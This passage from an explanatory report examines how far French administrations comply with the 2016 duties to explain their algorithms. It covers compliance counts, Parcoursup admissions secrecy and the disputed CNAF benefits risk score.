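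The distinction is defensible for the demand, since the overpayment exists however the inspector found it. It is less convincing for the inspection, which is intrusive in itself and which the person might have avoided with a lower score. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision when it played a decisive role in a bank's choice to lend. The Défenseur des droits asked whether the same reasoning should apply to benefit risk scores.

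Ducros and colleagues are more cautious. Because the EU court treated the score as a decision separate from the refusal of credit, they suggest that claimants might do better to challenge their selection for inspection directly. Even if claimants won, the secrecy exception for preventing offences could keep the score's criteria from them.

### Publishing code is not enough

Suppose the invented town published all its nursery software. Parents would have to read code to find the formula, and they still wouldn't know the ratings that the town had entered for them. The Défenseur des droits notes that access to an algorithm is not enough to understand its result. It suggests tools that let people change an input, such as their income bracket, and see how the result changes. A simple web form would be enough for the nursery.

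Code is more useful to an association or a researcher, who can check whether the software applies the weights the council voted for. If they also have the overall results, they can look for discrimination that no family could detect from its own score. In the example, the 40 points for work could exclude most families with an unemployed parent, which a letter about one child would not show.

In 2018 the Senate tried to replace the individual explanation with general information about changes to an algorithm's rules. Forteza (2018) argued in *Amendement no CL81* that general information was poorly suited to a decision about one person, and had the Assemblée nationale's committee remove the provision.

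## How far administrations explained their algorithms

Nobody knows how many French administrations comply with these duties. In late 2024 the Défenseur des droits was still recommending that the government start a national count of the administrations that publish their algorithms' rules. The evidence comes from interviews, reviews of government promises and lists compiled by volunteers, and nearly all of it points to weak compliance.

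### Interviews and promises, 2017 to 2023

According to the Open Government Partnership's *Transparency of Public Algorithms*, the news site Next INpact reported at the end of 2017 that many administrations were ignoring the law, months after that year's decree on notices and explanations.

Etalab then commissioned a study from students at the national school of administration, which trained senior civil servants. The students interviewed officials and academics, sent a questionnaire to legal, IT and operational staff, and delivered *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* in June 2019. These methods could show why administrations struggled, but not how many complied. The study was not an outside audit, since the students' main contact was Simon Chignard, Etalab's own adviser on algorithms.

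The students concluded that administrations were adopting the rules slowly and unevenly. Officials disagreed about what an algorithm was. One called it a mathematical formula, and another called it a mill for grinding data. Interviewees sometimes confused publishing an algorithm's rules with publishing its source code. Some ministries' lists left out the systems that make decisions about their own staff.

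The education ministry had made more progress than most. Its working group searched the register of personal data processing that the ministry already had to keep, and by May 2019 it had found about ten algorithms used in individual decisions. It planned to start with the most politically sensitive ones, since people were most likely to ask about those. But across the administrations the students visited, very few people had made any requests.

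France had meanwhile made promises to the Open Government Partnership, which reviews how far its members keep them. For 2018–2020 the government promised five case studies of public algorithms, recommendations to administrations, a guide to opening source code, and hackathons. The partnership rated completion as "limited". Etalab had published its guides and run a webinar, but the government had given the case studies a lower priority, and the reviewers found no evidence of the hackathons. They judged that even keeping every promise would have had only a minor effect, because the commitment did not require anyone to publish an algorithm. They advised France to include the publication of algorithms in its next plan.

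The next plan came closer to this. DINUM promised to help ministries build algorithm inventories, starting by March 2022, and to evaluate progress by the end of that year. The Open Government Partnership's *Build public algorithm registers* gives the outcome as "No notable Results", which in the Partnership's *France Results Report 2021–2023* (2025) means little or no positive change. The plan contained 59 commitments from 21 institutions. The official coordinating it also had other portfolios, and the post changed hands twice, which the reviewers thought had weakened monitoring.

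### Counts since 2024

For its 2024 report, the Défenseur des droits relied on lawyers and researchers who had followed the duty to publish rules since 2016, and did not carry out a count. Some of these experts said that the duty was not applied in practice, apart from a few exceptions. The institution's own complaints files were little help, because people usually contest the result of a decision and cannot see how the administration reached it. Complaints about Affelnet, the system that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools, were one exception, and some pointed to problems that might be systemic.

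The closest thing to a count covers local authorities. In *Mythes et enjeux de l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle dans les collectivités territoriales* (2025), written for Intercommunalités de France, Soizic Pénicaud found that only a handful of authorities published an inventory of their algorithms. She named eight: the Île-de-France region, the departments of Val-d'Oise and Ille-et-Vilaine, the cities of Paris, Antibes and Nantes, and the metropolitan authorities of Lille and Nantes. These were examples, so there may be others. But even eighty would be equivalent to only about 2% of the nearly 3,800 communes and groupings that OpenDataFrance put above the law's population threshold. The comparison is rough because some of the 3,800 have too few staff for the duty to apply.

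In November 2024 Pénicaud founded the Observatory of Public Algorithms with the sociologist Camille Girard-Chanudet and the designer Estelle Hary. The association is run by volunteers and has no funding. Seventy people contributed to the 2025 edition of its inventory. Pénicaud told a parliamentary inquiry on 17 March 2026 that the inventory listed 120 systems (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). The volunteers had found budget information for about 14 of them, or 12%, mostly in applications for government funding and reports by the Cour des comptes, the state's audit court. Pénicaud did not say how many of the 120 had an explicit notice, published rules or published code.

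Such figures, if calculated from the volunteers' list, would probably make administrations look more open than they are, because the volunteers work from public traces and miss any system that has left none. Notices might be an exception, because an administration may print them on letters that only the recipient sees. Pénicaud does not claim that the list is complete. She considers documentation the administration's job and pointed out that the Netherlands has an inventory of 1,384 systems, though she added that this had not prevented a recent Dutch scandal over a predictive system.

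Pénicaud used to work at DINUM, and a paper she wrote with Domagala and Chignard lists her affiliation as Etalab. She therefore knows the administration's difficulties at first hand. However, the 2021 account of the working group, the list of eight authorities and the evidence about the Observatory all come from her, so they are not independent sources.

The government's inspectorates reported in April 2026 that DINUM had counted more than 140 AI products in the state, with between 0 and 74 projects per ministry (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026, *Le déploiement de l’intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques*). The count includes tools that help officials summarise or translate documents, so it differs from a count of the algorithms covered by the 2016 law, which applies even to a plain spreadsheet if a town uses it to award nursery places.

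The inspectors mention transparency and explainability in their summary, but only as general requirements of French and European law. Neither the summary nor any of their thirteen proposals refers to the notices, individual explanations or published rules that the 2016 law requires. They propose that every administration keep a map of its AI projects, to show what tools are available and avoid building the same one twice. Nobody has asked administrations to add the 2016 law's requirements to such a map, though doing so would take little extra effort.

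### University admissions

University admissions did much to turn algorithms into a political issue in France. From 2009 to 2017, a national system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) matched school leavers' choices to places in higher education. The 2019 student report for Etalab describes two main criticisms of APB. The system drew lots between some applicants, which the education code did not allow, and it made decisions without human involvement, which data protection law banned at the time. The report identifies the controversy as the political origin of the 2016 law's duties on algorithms.

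In October 2016, the month the law passed, the education ministry answered a request for APB's source code by giving it to Droits des lycéens, an association that defends school students' rights. The ministry supplied the code as scanned pages, which made it hard to test because someone would have to retype it before a computer could run it.

The data protection regulator, CNIL, then gave the ministry formal notice over APB's fully automated decisions, and the government replaced the system with Parcoursup in 2018. The students pointed out that new data protection rules allowed such decisions less than a year after CNIL's notice.

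Parcoursup's national platform first sends each course the files of its applicants, taking account of certain geographical and social factors. Staff on the course then rank the applicants, either by reading the files or with the help of their own "local algorithm". The ministry published code for the national step in May 2018, but most of the criticism concerned the local rankings, which the published code did not cover.

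The law that created Parcoursup exempted those rankings from the CRPA's duties on algorithms, to protect the secrecy of teachers' deliberations. The students also mentioned a practical objection, that there were more than 14,000 local algorithms to publish. This objection is weak because each university would have to publish only its own.

According to the Open Government Partnership, the Défenseur des droits called in January 2019 for the publication of all national and local criteria. Soon afterwards, in a case brought by a student union, the administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the Université des Antilles to publish the sorting algorithm it had refused to release. On 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État overturned that order, holding that the special rules for admissions took precedence over the CRPA.

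The dispute then reached the Conseil constitutionnel, which upheld the exemption in decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020. It required each institution to publish, once the admissions round is over, the criteria it used to examine applications and the extent to which it relied on algorithms. Applicants got more than the ministry had wanted to give them, but less than families refused a nursery place, who can ask under the 2016 law for the weights applied to their own case.

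At the Assemblée nationale hearing, the deputy Philippe Latombe recalled that the administration had refused to publish Parcoursup's algorithm. CADA had favoured publication, but a court accepted that security flaws made publication risky. Pénicaud answered that the British government prefers to fix the flaws and publish. Because repairs take time, her answer is a better argument against refusing permanently to publish than against delaying publication.

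### The family benefits score

The national family benefits agency, CNAF, assigns claimants a risk score to help it choose whom to inspect. Pénicaud told the inquiry that the score came from a simple logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each characteristic a weight and converts the total into a probability. CNAF could explain such a model far more easily than most recent AI, so complexity is a poor reason for keeping it closed.

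According to the Défenseur des droits, CADA agreed with CNAF that the current model should stay secret, because publishing the variables and their weights would reveal how CNAF chose its targets and so increase the risk of individual or organised fraud. People could therefore request only the retired versions.

La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, obtained the code of two retired versions of the benefits offices' scoring algorithm and published it in November 2023. The code showed that having a low income or being unemployed raised a claimant's score. *Le Monde* followed in December with an investigation into profiling and discrimination by the offices.

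The retired versions make the fraud argument easier to judge. A dishonest claimant who knew which declarations attracted an inspection could falsify them. But claimants cannot become richer or find a job just to lower their score, so publishing criteria like these seems to carry little risk. CNAF could perhaps publish part of the model safely, although even a partial list might help someone work out the rest. Releasing only old versions is a cautious compromise. Researchers can check a model that has already affected people for discrimination, but a claimant facing an inspection today cannot tell whether the same criteria still apply.

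In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, arguing that it discriminated against poorer claimants and broke data protection law. In March 2026 Pénicaud still described the score as in use. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

### Why compliance was weak

The most common explanation for non-compliance is that it has no consequences. The CRPA's duties on algorithms carry no penalty, except that a fully automated decision is void if it lacks the required notice. The Défenseur des droits recommended a sanction for failing to publish the rules. It also noted that CADA has no authority to check compliance with some of the duties.

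The lack of a penalty cannot be the whole explanation, since Antibes published its inventory without facing one. But a comparison with data protection suggests that enforcement matters. The students who reported to Etalab found that explaining algorithms required much less work than the reorganisation needed to comply with the EU's data protection regulation. Administrations had managed that reorganisation, for which they had a dedicated regulator and deadlines.

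That comparison also weakens the explanation administrations gave most often, a shortage of staff and money. The students thought fear of the workload held administrations back as much as the workload itself. The lists completed so far are short, with seven algorithms in Antibes and about ten at the education ministry. Small authorities may still be short of staff, because one person may handle data, legal questions and IT. In larger ones, the work tends to fall between the legal department, the IT department and the office that makes the decisions, and often nobody is in charge of it.

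Many administrations also do not know what systems they have. Pénicaud told the inquiry that France Travail, the national employment agency, could not tell the Cour des comptes how much it had spent on AI in 2023 and 2024. By April 2026 Letier and colleagues had put its AI spending at €18.7 million for 2023–2025, so the agency's records may have improved. Unofficial use makes a complete list even harder to compile. Based on a survey of local government, the inspectors estimate that up to 40% of public officials may use AI tools without approval. An IT department's inventory would miss any individual decisions those tools influence.

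Administrations that rely on suppliers have a more limited excuse. A company that owns its code can prevent an administration from publishing it, and Pénicaud suggested exploring whether to require suppliers to hand over source code. Letier and colleagues proposed standard contract clauses on data ownership and the buyer's ability to change supplier, and called for contracts to require documentation and allow audits. But an administration can print a notice without the supplier's code, and a town that sets its own criteria for nursery places can publish them no matter who wrote the software.

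Ignorance of the rules was a good explanation in 2019, when Etalab's guide was new and officials told the students they needed a model notice. Etalab supplied one by October 2020 and an inventory template a few months later. Yet in 2024 the Défenseur des droits still described administrations that did not know what to write or how to answer a request. The students had partly foreseen that publishing guidance would not be enough to make people use it, and suggested that the prime minister sign an introduction to the guide to give it more weight. The Défenseur des droits asked for more resources for Etalab, or for another body dedicated to the task, and wanted the ministry responsible for local authorities to promote the guide.

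Pénicaud puts more weight on attitudes. She told the Assemblée nationale that administrations could open many algorithms without serious difficulty, and that they often publish least about the most critical ones. Parcoursup and the benefits score fit her description. The education ministry and CNAF have lawyers and technical staff, and they defended secrecy in formal proceedings, so a lack of skill or legal knowledge does not explain their position.

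Low demand probably made all of this worse, because officials could reasonably conclude that the public was not interested. The students found few requests in 2019, and the Défenseur des droits received few complaints in 2024. Demand was low partly because administrations had failed to comply, since people who receive no notice may not know that there is an algorithm to ask about.
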